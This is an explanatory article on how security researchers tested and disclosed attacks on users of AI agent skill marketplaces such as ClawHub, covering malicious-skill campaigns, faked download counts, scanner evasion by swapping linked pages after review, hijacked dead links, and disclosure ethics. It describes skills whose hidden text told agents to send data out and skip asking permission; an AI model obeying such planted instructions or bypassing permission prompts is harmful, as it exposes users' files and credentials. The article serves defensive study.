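# Testing attacks on live users of AI agent marketplaces: how security researchers run and disclose such tests

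## Agent marketplaces and the disclosure rules researchers inherited

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as files, a web browser or a command line, using the permissions of the person who runs it. That person can extend it with a skill, a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads and follows. People install skills and other add-ons from marketplaces, which are public sites or repositories. Some marketplaces let almost anyone publish.

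Criminals also publish on agent marketplaces. Security researchers can show how exposed users are in several ways, and live demonstrations raise the hardest questions. In a live demonstration, researchers publish a skill with a harmless payload (what the test makes the agent do once the attack has worked) and wait for strangers' agents to run it. Those strangers are live users who never agreed to take part. Researchers and vendors developed the established rules for reporting flaws mostly for software that a tester could install and break in private, and those rules fit a marketplace badly.

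### What a skill can do

Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent Claude Code in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI also support it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual package as a text file with a short header and prose instructions, plus optional scripts and reference files. The agent reads the header first, loads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and runs the scripts only if it needs them.

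So a skill's instructions work like code. An agent that reads "send the report to this address" in a skill may send it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically gives it everything the user can do on that machine. A browser extension, by contrast, runs inside the browser's sandbox. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, observes that nothing separates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts where the user has already logged in.

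Users approve skills before installing them, but they accept the whole skill without reviewing what it can do, a problem Liu, Wang and colleagues call the consent gap. From then on, the skill can read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval. They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Cato CTRL built a skill presented as a GIF maker and used it to download ransomware.

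A skill can also change after someone has checked it. If its instructions send the agent to a web page or an outside script, whoever controls that page or script can rewrite it after the review. An attacker can take over an honest author's account. Many marketplaces host no files and only index repositories elsewhere, which may disappear. When Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025, two months after the format appeared, 17.3 per cent of them pointed to a repository that no longer existed. A scanner, a tool that checks whether a skill is safe, can assess only the content available when it runs.

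### The ClawHub audit

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an agent that people host on their own computers. According to The Hacker News, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish there in February 2026. That month Koi, a company that sells security tools, audited all 2,857 skills on the site and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of those to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

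The professional-looking listings told users to install a "prerequisite" that was actually a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The listings posed as wallet trackers, YouTube downloaders and connectors for Google Workspace, and 29 of them used slight variations on ClawHub's own name. One of the six skills outside the campaign was a supposed weather tool that sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

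By 16 February Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so their share had fallen from about 12 per cent to under 8. Koi has an interest in reporting alarming numbers, and its write-up also advertises its own scanner. The write-up is narrated by an OpenClaw bot, though a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated the findings. Other companies also found malicious skills. Unit 42 cites Trend Micro, which separately confirmed password-stealing skills on ClawHub, and Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17 per cent of the OpenClaw skills it analysed.

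There is therefore good evidence that malware reached the marketplace. Estimates of how common it is depend heavily on the marketplace studied and the strictness of the test. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined 98,380 skills in two other marketplaces, counted a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved when run, and confirmed 157, or 0.16 per cent. One publisher accounted for 54 per cent of those. When a single operation can publish hundreds of near-identical listings, the percentage mostly reflects how many it published that month.

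These figures are also counts of listings, so they don't show how many people installed a malicious skill or how many agents then obeyed it. Researchers run live demonstrations to try to find out.

### Where coordinated disclosure came from

In the early 1990s, a researcher who found a flaw in a product would typically tell the vendor or CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and then wait. Some vendors did nothing for a very long time, so frustrated researchers began publishing the full technical details, notably on Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that only publicity made vendors write patches, and that users had a right to know what they were running. Vendors replied that publishing the details helped attackers. Scott Culp of Microsoft made that argument in a 2001 essay, calling the practice "information anarchy".

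Most of the industry settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher privately tells those who can fix a flaw, then publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. CERT/CC's broader 2017 guide describes the roles of finder, reporter, vendor and deployer (whoever has to install the patch), as well as a coordinator who can step in when a case involves many vendors or when the reporter and vendor stop talking.

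Researchers still had no settled rule for how long to wait before publishing a flaw. The best-known answer came from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Project Zero (2019) explains that Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never arrived. The team switched to a fixed 90-day deadline, and by July 2025 it had published 95 of the 2,131 flaws under that deadline without a patch.

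The rule for publishing details after an early fix has changed several times. Willis (2020) announced that the team would publish details on day 90 even if the vendor had patched on day 20. A year later, Willis (2021) replaced this with "90+30", under which the team published 30 days after any patch released within 90 days, to give users time to install it.

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra month of silence. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, says the month now protects little because language models help attackers find the same flaws independently and turn a patch into a working exploit almost at once. The team now publishes 90 days after its report whether or not a fix exists. The wait will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028 (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026). A separate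 Google policy sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

At first, the new rule delays publication for vendors that patch quickly. In a worked example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw patched on day 47 would have been published on day 77 under the old rule, but is now published on day 90. Later steps shorten the timeline, and Anthropic is shortening its deadlines too. From January 2027 it will give vendors 30 days for serious flaws that its models find and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, doubts this will work and expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up".

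### Two assumptions that marketplaces break

The debate over disclosure deadlines assumes two things. The first is that researchers attack their own copy of the software. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, a public log of the team's pending reports, lists many image decoders, graphics drivers and operating-system components. Researchers can run any of these on their own device and crash it repeatedly without affecting anyone else's. The result still applies to everyone else because they run the same code.

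Researchers who test websites have long had to make exceptions to this assumption because there is only one live site. They can often use two accounts of their own and attack one from the other. On a marketplace, a researcher can similarly upload a skill and install it on a private agent, but this tests only part of the attack. The full attack also depends on whether strangers pick that listing out of thousands, what permissions they have given their agents, and whether they read a warning before clicking through it. Researchers can't test these in a private copy of the marketplace because it would have no strangers in it.

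The rules also assume that one vendor can fix the flaw. Project Zero sends each report to the vendor or open-source project responsible for the fix, and its public log has a single "Reported to" column. By default, it doesn't share reports with other affected organisations, because wider sharing has led to leaks and slower patches.

The 90-day disclosure deadline was already hard to apply to some ordinary software. Willis (2025) describes an "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a chip or driver has a fix ready but the companies that build it into their products haven't shipped it. His answer was to announce, within about a week of each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without technical details. In those cases a patch exists and has to reach users, but a malicious skill may have no patch at all. The marketplace can delete the listing, but the files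 stay in the repository, other marketplaces may index the same repository, and people who installed the skill still have it. Marketplaces also don't control the underlying design decision that agents follow a skill's text with their users' permissions. It is therefore unclear who should be given the 90 days to fix the problem.

The usual defence of disclosure deadlines is weaker here as well. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm in the short term, because its reports usually cover one link in a chain of exploits and attackers need a lot of skilled work to build the rest. It makes an exception for design flaws and logic bugs, which attackers prefer because they take little extra work. An attack that consists of a convincing listing and a few paragraphs of English falls under that exception. The ClawHavoc operators clearly knew the general technique already,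 though, so keeping it quiet protects nobody. Withholding the details of a particular bypass might still protect users.

### Who can act on a finding

In place of one vendor, a researcher faces up to seven parties, each in charge of a piece.

| Party | What it controls | What remains if it acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Who may publish, how listings rank, which ones stay up | Files in the repository, listings elsewhere, installed copies |
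| Repository maintainer | The files that a listing points to | Installed copies and any duplicates |
| Skill author | The skill's text and scripts, and often the outside pages it uses | Everything, if the author is the attacker or has lost the account |
| Scanner maker | The verdict that users and marketplaces see | Skills already installed on the strength of an earlier verdict |
| Agent maker | How far the agent trusts a skill and when it asks the user | The same skill running on other makers' agents |
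| Impersonated brand | Its name, its legal claims and its line to customers | The skill under a different name |
| User | The agent's permissions, the installed copy, the passwords | Every other user |

Some of these roles overlap. The skill author is often also the repository maintainer, and Koi both audited ClawHub and makes a scanner for it. Some parties can also act quickly once they know about a problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues reported 157 malicious skills, and all of them were removed.

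### Four kinds of test

Marketplace tests differ most in how much contact they have with other people, so it helps to sort them by level of contact before arguing about any one of them.

Reading public listings is the least intrusive method. Liu, Wang and colleagues downloaded skills from two marketplaces, analysed 31,132 of them with automated tools without running any on an agent, and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent. The results are ambiguous because their definition of a vulnerability includes careless code and risky habits as well as malice, and researchers often can't tell which it is from a skill's text.

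Researchers can learn more by running skills on their own machines. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers, planted fake credentials for them to steal, and recorded what happened. Of these, 762 warranted a closer look, and manual review narrowed them to 157. This kind of test involves little contact with outsiders, but a malicious skill may call its owner's server, which could reveal to the attacker that someone is examining it.

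A researcher can test the marketplace itself by uploading a skill that nobody else installs, to see whether the marketplace accepts it and what the scanner reports. The researcher's own agent can then install the skill, and a callback (a message the payload sends to show that it ran) confirms that the whole path from upload to execution works. This test needs no live users, but it involves the marketplace's staff and systems, and perhaps those of the scanner's maker, without their agreement unless the researcher has asked.

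A live demonstration lets strangers install the skill, as the AIR test did in 2026. Of the four kinds of test, only this one can measure real-world reach, meaning how many people, accounts or agents the test touched. It is also the only one in which a researcher's mistake can affect the computer of someone who did not agree to take part.

An upload test can accidentally become a live demonstration, because anyone can install from a public listing and a single installation by a stranger creates a live user. A researcher who wants to avoid this has to keep the listing up no longer than the scanner needs and check afterwards that every callback came from the researcher's own machines.

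## What the 2026 live demonstrations did

In January 2026, a security researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, got strangers to run a harmless test skill from ClawHub. AIR, a security startup, ran a similar test in June, on what it says was a far larger scale. It also took over dead web links that hundreds of skills published by other people still relied on. Almost every figure for how many people these tests reached comes from the researchers or, in the last case, from an investor in AIR.

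### O'Reilly's skill on ClawHub

In late January, O'Reilly, the founder of the security company Dvuln, described three attacks on OpenClaw in long posts on X. The agent had until then been called Clawdbot, and its marketplace was still called ClawdHub. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* covers all three attacks. In the first, he showed that outsiders could get into agents whose owners had left them exposed to the internet. The second was the live demonstration. In the third, he got his own script to run on the marketplace's website.

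He targeted the signals that people rely on when they choose a skill. In an interview for The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, he argued that users wrongly take a high download count, an official listing or a permission prompt as proof of safety.

O'Reilly called his skill "What Would Elon Do?" and promised that it would help people make decisions like Elon Musk. He then pushed its download count above 4,000, which was possible because the marketplace's counter didn't limit requests or check for repeat downloads by the same person. ClawdHub encouraged users to sort by popularity, so the fake count put the skill at the top of the list, where real users found it.

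According to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts*, the security company Silverfort later also inflated a skill's download count on ClawHub, and the higher rank led to installations and runs on outsiders' machines. Silverfort's evidence is self-reported too, but two separate tests make it more believable that faked popularity brings in real users.

MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, included O'Reilly's test in its investigation of OpenClaw. Prompt Risk DB's *Supply chain compromise via poisoned ClawdBot skill* reproduces MITRE's longer, step-by-step case study of the attack. A user asked the agent what Elon would do. The agent loaded the skill and read all its files, including instructions to contact a server that O'Reilly ran. Users would have struggled to spot those instructions beforehand, because ClawdHub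 didn't display every file in a skill.

The agent asked the user for permission before contacting the server. O'Reilly had registered a web address that looked like the marketplace's own, and users who saw it in the prompt clicked to confirm. He told The Stack that people stop reading permission prompts after the first few and click "Allow" to make them go away. After the user agreed, the agent contacted the server and the message "YOU JUST GOT PWNED (harmlessly.)" appeared on the user's screen.

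The 4,000 downloads came from O'Reilly's script, and the skill's real reach was much smaller. The Stack reports that developers in seven countries downloaded it before he called off the experiment. O'Reilly wrote on Reddit that he had watched developers in seven countries execute commands on their machines. According to a secondhand account of that post, 16 people did so in eight hours.

Later summaries make it easy to confuse the number of downloads with the number of people. MITRE writes that the test achieved "4,000+ downloads within a single hour", which a reader could take to mean 4,000 people. SecureClaw's *What would Elon do*, a listing on a site that rates skills, shows 4,501 downloads and 3 installs. The listing doesn't define an install, so it doesn't establish how many people ran the skill, but the gap suggests that downloads are a poor measure of that number.

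O'Reilly later replaced the skill with a version that only explains the test. Playbooks' *wed skill* carries a copy, in which he writes that the original sent only "an anonymous ping" to count how often it ran, and that he never collected user data. The claim about user data is a little too strong, because his server must have received the sender's IP address with each ping, as it would with any web request, though he may not have kept the addresses. They are probably how he knew which countries the developers were in.

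People who ran the skill saw the on-screen message straight away. O'Reilly told 404 Media that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, "immediately engaged" with his reports and began releasing fixes, some of which O'Reilly said he had submitted himself. Steinberger didn't answer 404 Media's request for comment. In a post on X that didn't name O'Reilly, he complained about the abuse he was getting over a free hobby project less than three months old, and about security researchers who demanded a bounty for their findings. Neither outlet reports when O'Reilly first contacted him, so it isn't clear whether Steinberger knew about the fake skill while strangers were still installing it.

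### The skill that Cisco called malware

Soon after O'Reilly's posts, Chang, Narajala and Habler, who work on AI security at Cisco, ran a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw. They used it to introduce Cisco's new Skill Scanner, which found nine problems with the skill, two of them critical. They called the skill "functionally malware". By their account, it contained instructions for the agent to send data to the skill author's server without the user noticing, and to override its own safety rules so that it wouldn't ask first.

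Their post doesn't name the author or mention a security test, but the skill was almost certainly O'Reilly's. It had the same name, contacted its author's server, and ranked first in the same marketplace because someone had inflated its popularity. Another skill is unlikely to have matched all of that within a few weeks.

The accounts differ on whether users had any warning. In MITRE's case study, Claude Code asks for permission, whereas Chang and colleagues, describing Cisco's test of OpenClaw, report that the command runs silently. Both could be right because the agents are different. The skill's text may have told both agents not to ask, and only Claude Code asked anyway. If so, O'Reilly's users had a chance to refuse only if they ran Claude Code.

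Cisco's harshest finding, "active data exfiltration", is also compatible with O'Reilly's claim that he took nothing. Chang and colleagues don't specify what data the skill sent, and a bare ping to an outside server could trigger the same alarm as sending a stolen password. Their label fairly describes the file, because a test skill has to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for, and a scanner can't determine the author's intentions. But several people commenting under Cisco's post took the skill for a real attack.

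Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, relayed a much more alarming claim, which came from the security company GoPlus through another news outlet, Foresight News. According to this claim, the skill was a Trojan, a program that hides its real purpose. It supposedly stole login keys, browser cookies and the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets, gave the attackers remote control of the machine, and caused users to lose money.

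This is hard to reconcile with the better evidence. Chang and colleagues had the skill's files and every reason to report the worst they found, but they mention no wallets, cookies or remote control. MITRE's case study records no harm. GoPlus may have examined a different skill with the same name, or described what such a skill could do as if it had happened. O'Reilly's account is more credible, though nobody has published server logs that would prove it.

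An outside team has confirmed the most important technical point, that the skill made an agent contact the skill author's server. The number of people who ran the skill comes only from O'Reilly. MITRE worked from incidents that the security community had reported, and its entry includes no independent count.

### What AIR sells

AIR sells protection against the kind of attack it demonstrates. Its founders, Yair Saban and Niv Hoffman, served in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. One product vets add-ons before an agent can install them, and another monitors what agents do while they run. A third lets a company set rules for all its agents and remove a bad skill from thousands of them at once.

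In September 2026 AIR announced $50 million in funding. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, led AIR's first investment round and has invested again. Sequoia's *Partnering with Air* explains why the firm likes the founders, and their live demonstrations are a large part of the reason. It praises AIR for working in a fixed order: "find the hole, prove it, publish it, then ship the thing that closes it".

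The founders published attacks before they had anything to sell. They built a system called MOAK that takes a newly announced software flaw and produces a working exploit without human help, which took 21 minutes in one demonstration. Sequoia Capital says the founders released MOAK to the public to warn an industry that was underestimating what AI can do for attackers.

AIR's findings may still be true, and others in this field also have commercial interests. Cisco used O'Reilly's skill to promote a scanner, Koi did the same with its audit of ClawHub, and O'Reilly runs a security company. But AIR benefits directly from reporting that its skill reached many agents, because customers who hear that a fake skill got into thousands of agents have a reason to buy a product that blocks fake skills. Outsiders also can't see the records behind AIR's figures.

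### AIR's fake landing-page skill

The Hacker News gives the fullest press account of the June test. AIR wanted to show that the usual signs of a trustworthy skill would all fail together. It concentrated on two: a clean scanner result and GitHub stars, which users give to code repositories they like and many people treat as a mark of quality.

AIR wrote a skill that it presented as a way to build a landing page (a single web page that promotes a product) with Google's design tool Stitch. It submitted the skill to an existing repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days. Anyone who looked up the skill then saw the repository's stars, so AIR didn't have to earn any for it. AIR then ran an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who are less likely than programmers to read a skill's files.

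The skill told the agent to install Stitch software by following the instructions on an outside web page. The page's address looked like Google's, but AIR controlled it. At first it led to Google's real documentation. AIR tried scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and skills.sh, another skill marketplace. They inspected only the files in the package and marked the skill as safe.

AIR waited until many people had installed the skill, then replaced the page it linked to with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and, according to the company, did nothing else. A user who read the skill and followed its link on the day of installation would have found only genuine Google documentation.

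AIR counted the emails that came back and says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, which it presumably recognised from the company names in the addresses. It also claims it could have taken full control of every agent it reached. That is plausible in general, but agents differ in what their owners let them do.

Even if the 26,000 figure is exact, it isn't a measure of how many people an ordinary malicious skill would reach. AIR paid for an ad and chose its audience, so part of the figure reflects advertising. Press accounts don't report what the ad cost or how many installations came from it rather than from the repository. A criminal could also buy ads. The figure is best read as what one determined team could achieve with a well-placed listing and some marketing.

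AIR collected more information from each person than O'Reilly did. Email addresses identify their owners, and if the count is right, AIR obtained thousands of them from people who thought they were installing a design tool. The Hacker News doesn't report how long AIR kept the addresses or whether it wrote to their owners.

The press accounts also contain no mention of a private report to the repository's maintainers, to Google, or to the companies whose scanners had passed the skill, no response from any of them, and no date for when AIR took down the script. News articles about attacks often leave out such correspondence, so AIR may have handled all of this carefully, and the omissions are not evidence that it skipped these steps. But this coverage alone doesn't justify citing the test as a model of good disclosure.

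The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* follows The Hacker News's account too closely to count as independent confirmation. Both outlets warn that the reach, the corporate accounts and the claim of full control come from AIR alone. The repository's public history should show whether and when the maintainers accepted the skill, but the 26,000 figure depends on records that only AIR holds.

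The method is much better supported. Three weeks before AIR published, the security firm Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's own malware detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Criminals had been keeping the payload on an outside page for months, and Anthropic's documentation already warned about skills that fetch outside pages. The Next Web adds that, in separate research, seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the skills that any of them flagged.

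People who followed the field already had good reason to distrust a clean scan. AIR added evidence that a bad skill could pass all the checks in one run and then reach many ordinary people. The number of people reached is the newest part of its result and has the weakest support.

### SkillJacking

AIR's other project, SkillJacking, used other people's skills instead of a fake one. These skills still sent agents to outside pages whose owners had abandoned them. Anyone who registers the lapsed web address or account name behind such a link can usually control what it serves, and agents that still have the skill will fetch that content.

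Sequoia Capital reports that AIR found 925 live skills relying on dead links, registered those links and "took control of the roughly 134,000 agents" that had installed the skills. It adds that every public scanner AIR tested missed the problem. AIR released its own scanner, ScanAir, on the day it published the research.

The basic finding is easy to believe because Liu, Wang and colleagues had already found many skills pointing to repositories that no longer existed. The figure of 134,000 agents is also not implausibly high, at about 145 per skill. But both of AIR's numbers come from a firm that owns part of the company, in a public explanation of why it had just invested more.

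Sequoia doesn't say whether AIR ran anything on those agents, which is the most important question. "Took control" could mean that AIR sent the agents instructions and they obeyed, or only that AIR owned the links and could have sent instructions. Sequoia describes June's fake skill as having reached agents, but it mentions no script, callback or user data. That omission makes the second reading somewhat more likely, but not certain.

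The answer also affects what the 134,000 figure measures. AIR may have added up the installation figures that marketplaces display. That total would include people who tried a skill once and deleted it, count anyone with two of the skills twice, and include any faked installs, which O'Reilly showed can be numerous. Or AIR may have counted the agents that contacted its newly registered links. That would be much stronger evidence, because those agents were still fetching instructions from an address that a stranger now owned. It would also mean that AIR's servers had received connection data from people who had never heard of the company, even if the servers sent nothing back.

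The users in the SkillJacking test had done less to get involved than those in the other two tests, where O'Reilly and AIR each had to lure someone into installing a fake skill. The SkillJacking users had installed other people's skills, perhaps months earlier, and AIR then gained power over them without their doing anything more. They therefore had no obvious moment to notice something odd and back out.

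On the other hand, AIR may well have protected users. If it registered the links and served nothing harmful from them, 925 skills became safer for as long as it kept them, because attackers could not register the same links. For much the same reason, security researchers have long taken over web addresses that malware depends on.

Sequoia doesn't mention whether AIR told the skills' authors, the marketplaces that list the skills or the people who had installed them, though it quite possibly did. Someone needs to tell them, because the protection lasts only while AIR keeps up the registrations. If AIR lets a registration lapse before the author changes the link or the marketplace removes the skill, anyone who picks up that registration will be able to send instructions to the same agents.

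## Decide whether the test needs live users

Before planning a live demonstration, a researcher should write down the claim they need to establish, then look for the least intrusive test that could do so. The claim "skill marketplaces are unsafe" is too broad. AIR's June test combined four narrower claims: a scanner misses a class of skill, an agent obeys a hidden instruction, a marketplace accepts the skill, and people install and run it. Only the last needs other people to test it, and even then volunteers or the marketplace's own records may be enough.

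The written claim should name the product and version, and the researcher should decide in advance what result would disprove it. For example, the claim "This scanner passes skills that fetch instructions from an outside page" is false if the scanner flags them. The researcher then starts with the test that involves the least contact with outsiders, and moves to a more intrusive one only after writing down what the first test can't settle. Each claim gets its own test, so that the researcher doesn't involve strangers just to answer a question about a scanner.

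### A scanner misses a class of skill

A researcher can usually test a scanner without uploading anything. Cisco's scanner is open source and runs on the researcher's own computer. OpenClaw's ClawScan includes a saved set of checks that matches what ClawHub runs on real submissions. ClawHub may change its settings, so the researcher should record the version and the date.

Researchers can also use existing collections of skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) provides cleaned-up copies of 67,453 skill versions from the ClawHub marketplace, with verdicts from three kinds of scanner. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) is a set of malicious skills for comparing scanners. Its creators handled every skill as untrusted text and never ran one.

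In June 2026, Samuel Judson and Tjaden Hess tested skill scanners with four malicious skills they had written (Trail of Bits, *The sorry state of skill distribution*, 2026). They wrote three of them in less than an hour, and the fourth took a few hours of trial and error. Every scanner they tried, including Cisco's and ClawHub's, passed at least one of the four. Cisco's scanner gave the fourth skill three low-severity warnings but rated it safe overall. Judson and Hess sent Cisco a code change that blocks one of their attacks, but they acknowledge that it doesn't stop the fourth skill.

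They also found that Anthropic's official skills for Office documents contain a script that behaves very suspiciously, most likely for a legitimate reason. A scanner test should include harmless skills like these, because a scanner that rejected everything would catch every attack but be useless.

Trail of Bits reports no test on live users, but it put the skills where strangers could install them. All four are in a public GitHub repository, and two of the scan results in the post come from skills.sh, so at least two of the skills probably had listings there. The repository carries a warning not to install them, according to VPNCentral's *Trail of Bits says AI skill scanners from ClawHub, Cisco, and skills.sh*. Judson and Hess don't report whether anyone installed the skills or whether they took any listings down.

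Samples in a public repository can also spread to other sites. nklisch's *malicious-skill* is a harmless file written to test a scanner, but the outside registry SkillsCat lists it with a ready-made installation command.

### An agent obeys a hidden instruction

Researchers can answer this question by testing their own agents. The experiments in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) are a good model. The researchers ran agents in containers on their own machines, using their own accounts, harmless files and inert markers, which show that an agent followed an instruction but have no other effect.

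An attack's success varies with the agent and the language model behind it, so one successful run isn't enough. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that get a skill's name wrong and fetch an impostor. OpenClaw followed the impostor's instruction to run a script in 10 out of 10 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in 4 out of 10 with GPT-5.4 Codex.

A private test can also show clearly that an agent refused an attack. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent refused every disguised instruction the researchers tried, though they warn that other wording or later models might give a different result. Refusals are harder to detect in a live demonstration, because a missing callback from a stranger's computer could also mean that the user never used the skill or that a firewall blocked the message.

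### A marketplace accepts the skill

Testing whether a marketplace would accept a skill usually requires uploading one. *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a test that the security company CertiK ran in March 2026. CertiK published a web-search skill on ClawHub with a deliberate flaw in otherwise ordinary-looking code. OpenClaw's own review marked the skill as suspicious, but ClawHub let people install it without a meaningful warning before VirusTotal, an outside scanning service, had finished its check, which could take hours or days.

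For comparison, CertiK installed two skills that were already on the marketplace. One had clean verdicts and installed without a prompt. VirusTotal had flagged the other, and ClawHub asked for confirmation. CertiK then had its own agent use the flawed skill and exploited the flaw to open the calculator on its demonstration machine, a common way to prove that an attacker could run any program there.

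CertiK proved all its claims without running anything on a stranger's computer. But strangers could have installed the skill, which would have given them a real security hole. CertiK doesn't report whether anyone did, how long the listing stayed up or whether it told OpenClaw before publishing. It needed a real flaw to test whether the reviewers would notice it, and that made it more important to take the listing down quickly.

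Spira and colleagues used a safer design. With an ethics board's approval, they published skills on ClawHub that did only what the originals did, and later removed them. They kept the version with the payload where no outsider could get it. This doesn't show that ClawHub would have accepted the harmful version, but a researcher can mostly find that out by running the marketplace's checks on it privately.

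Even a brief upload may leave copies behind. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* reports that ClawHub's official GitHub repository backs up the marketplace. ClawHub's team removed malicious skills from the marketplace but left them in the backup, which many people copy for their own use. A researcher therefore shouldn't upload anything that would be dangerous if it stayed public.

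### People install and run the skill

According to Corbridge in *Agent Skill Security Issues*, O'Reilly wanted to prove that random people would install malicious skills. Testing this claim does require other people, but a researcher can study them without deceiving strangers.

The marketplace may already have the data. skills.sh publishes each skill's install count and the date it first appeared. For example, oakencore's *clickfix-test* (2026) has two installs and dates from 8 February. ClawHub publishes download counts, but these are easy to inflate and can disappear. Rotifer, which makes its own scanner, reports that ClawHub's most downloaded skill disappeared from the download figures after ClawHub flagged it as suspicious. The marketplace's internal logs would be much better evidence. Its staff could count the accounts that installed each malicious skill they have removed, and share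 the totals without naming anyone. Researchers would then have data from real attacks and wouldn't need to stage one.

Researchers can also recruit people who already use agents, give each volunteer a test computer and a private copy of the marketplace, and observe which skills they choose and which warnings they dismiss. Volunteers may be more careless with a borrowed computer than with their own, or more careful because someone is watching, so the absolute numbers may be unreliable. Researchers can still compare groups. If volunteers who see a high star count choose a bad skill twice as often as those who don't, the marketplace's operators can act on that result.

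A live demonstration is worth considering when neither source can answer a specific question and someone would act on the answer. A good question is whether people using their own computers and accounts still read a particular warning. "How many people could an attacker reach?" is too vague, because the total depends heavily on how much the attacker spends on advertising.

### The case for live demonstrations

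Vendors and buyers can easily dismiss a laboratory result. A vendor may call the flaw intended behaviour or insist that real users would notice the warning. The second claim is harder to maintain once a researcher has counted real users who missed the warning.

But real attacks also put pressure on vendors. Trail of Bits notes that security companies launched skill scanners after a series of both compromises and demonstrations, so it isn't clear how much the demonstrations contributed. If a vendor hasn't acted after hundreds of malicious skills, it probably won't act because of a harmless one.

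Defenders' best argument for live demonstrations is that nobody outside the marketplace knows how many people would run a malicious skill. Testing volunteers doesn't fully answer this, because they aren't quite in the same position as people at home. But researchers can't say the answer is unavailable if they haven't asked the marketplace for its records. If the marketplace refuses to share them, the case for a live test is stronger.

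Criminals already publish malicious skills, which reduces the need for a demonstration because researchers can study the evidence real attacks leave. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 30 malicious skills that came to light in February, some of which were still available when the report appeared in May. Unit 42 found malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May, even though the marketplace was scanning uploads by then. A skill that sends one harmless message adds very little risk compared with these, but researchers still need permission to use other people's computers.

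### The case against

The most basic objection is that live users haven't agreed to take part. Defenders reply that asking first would spoil the measurement, because people who know about a test read warnings more carefully, and that ethics boards sometimes waive consent when the risk is very small. That is a good reply if someone independent has judged the risk, but not if a company has only its own assurance that the skill is harmless. People who find out later may be angry anyway, as they were after the Linux kernel and Reddit studies.

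A live test can also have side effects. An agent might retry an instruction hundreds of times or add confidential text to the message it sends back. On a work computer, a callback to an unknown server could set off an alarm that a security team has to investigate in the middle of the night. A researcher can reduce these risks by having a script send one fixed message instead of letting the agent write it. Serious harm is then unlikely, but the researcher can't rule it out, because nobody can test a skill on every user's set-up in advance.

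Others may also copy a published demonstration. Researchers usually answer that criminals already know the method, as they did in AIR's case. Researchers can also leave out details that would save an attacker work, as Spira and colleagues did. Copying by less careful researchers is harder to prevent. A company that sees a rival get press coverage for a test involving 26,000 agents may try for 50,000 with a riskier payload.

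A live test may also add little once the flaw is known. The Hacker News concludes that AIR mostly combined several known weaknesses in one run rather than exposing a new bug. The combination was arguably worth testing, because defences that fail separately might still catch an attack together, but AIR could have tested most of it by installing the skill on its own agents. Involving strangers added only AIR's count and evidence that people would respond to the ad.

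Critics also suspect that companies run these tests for publicity. AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace and ended its write-up by promoting it. But companies that test only in the lab also have products to promote. CertiK advertises its skill scanner, and Trail of Bits recommends its own curated collection of skills. A company can check its motives by asking whether it would still run the test if it could publish the finding but not the number of people reached.

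### The Menlo Report's four principles

Reviewers need more than the arguments above to decide on a particular proposal. The best-known ethical framework for this kind of research is *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012). Dittrich and Kenneally worked with a group of researchers and lawyers to adapt three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to the ethics of medical and behavioural research, and add a fourth. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work, but Dittrich, Bailey and Kenneally (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, say it is guidance, not official policy. They address it to corporate and independent researchers as well as academics, so a startup can't dismiss it as university rules.

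*The Menlo Report* puts more weight on whether a study could harm people than on whether it involves human subjects, which is where traditional reviews start. This applies even if the researchers deal only with software. For example, a researcher who takes over abandoned web links has to consider the users, even without contacting any of them.

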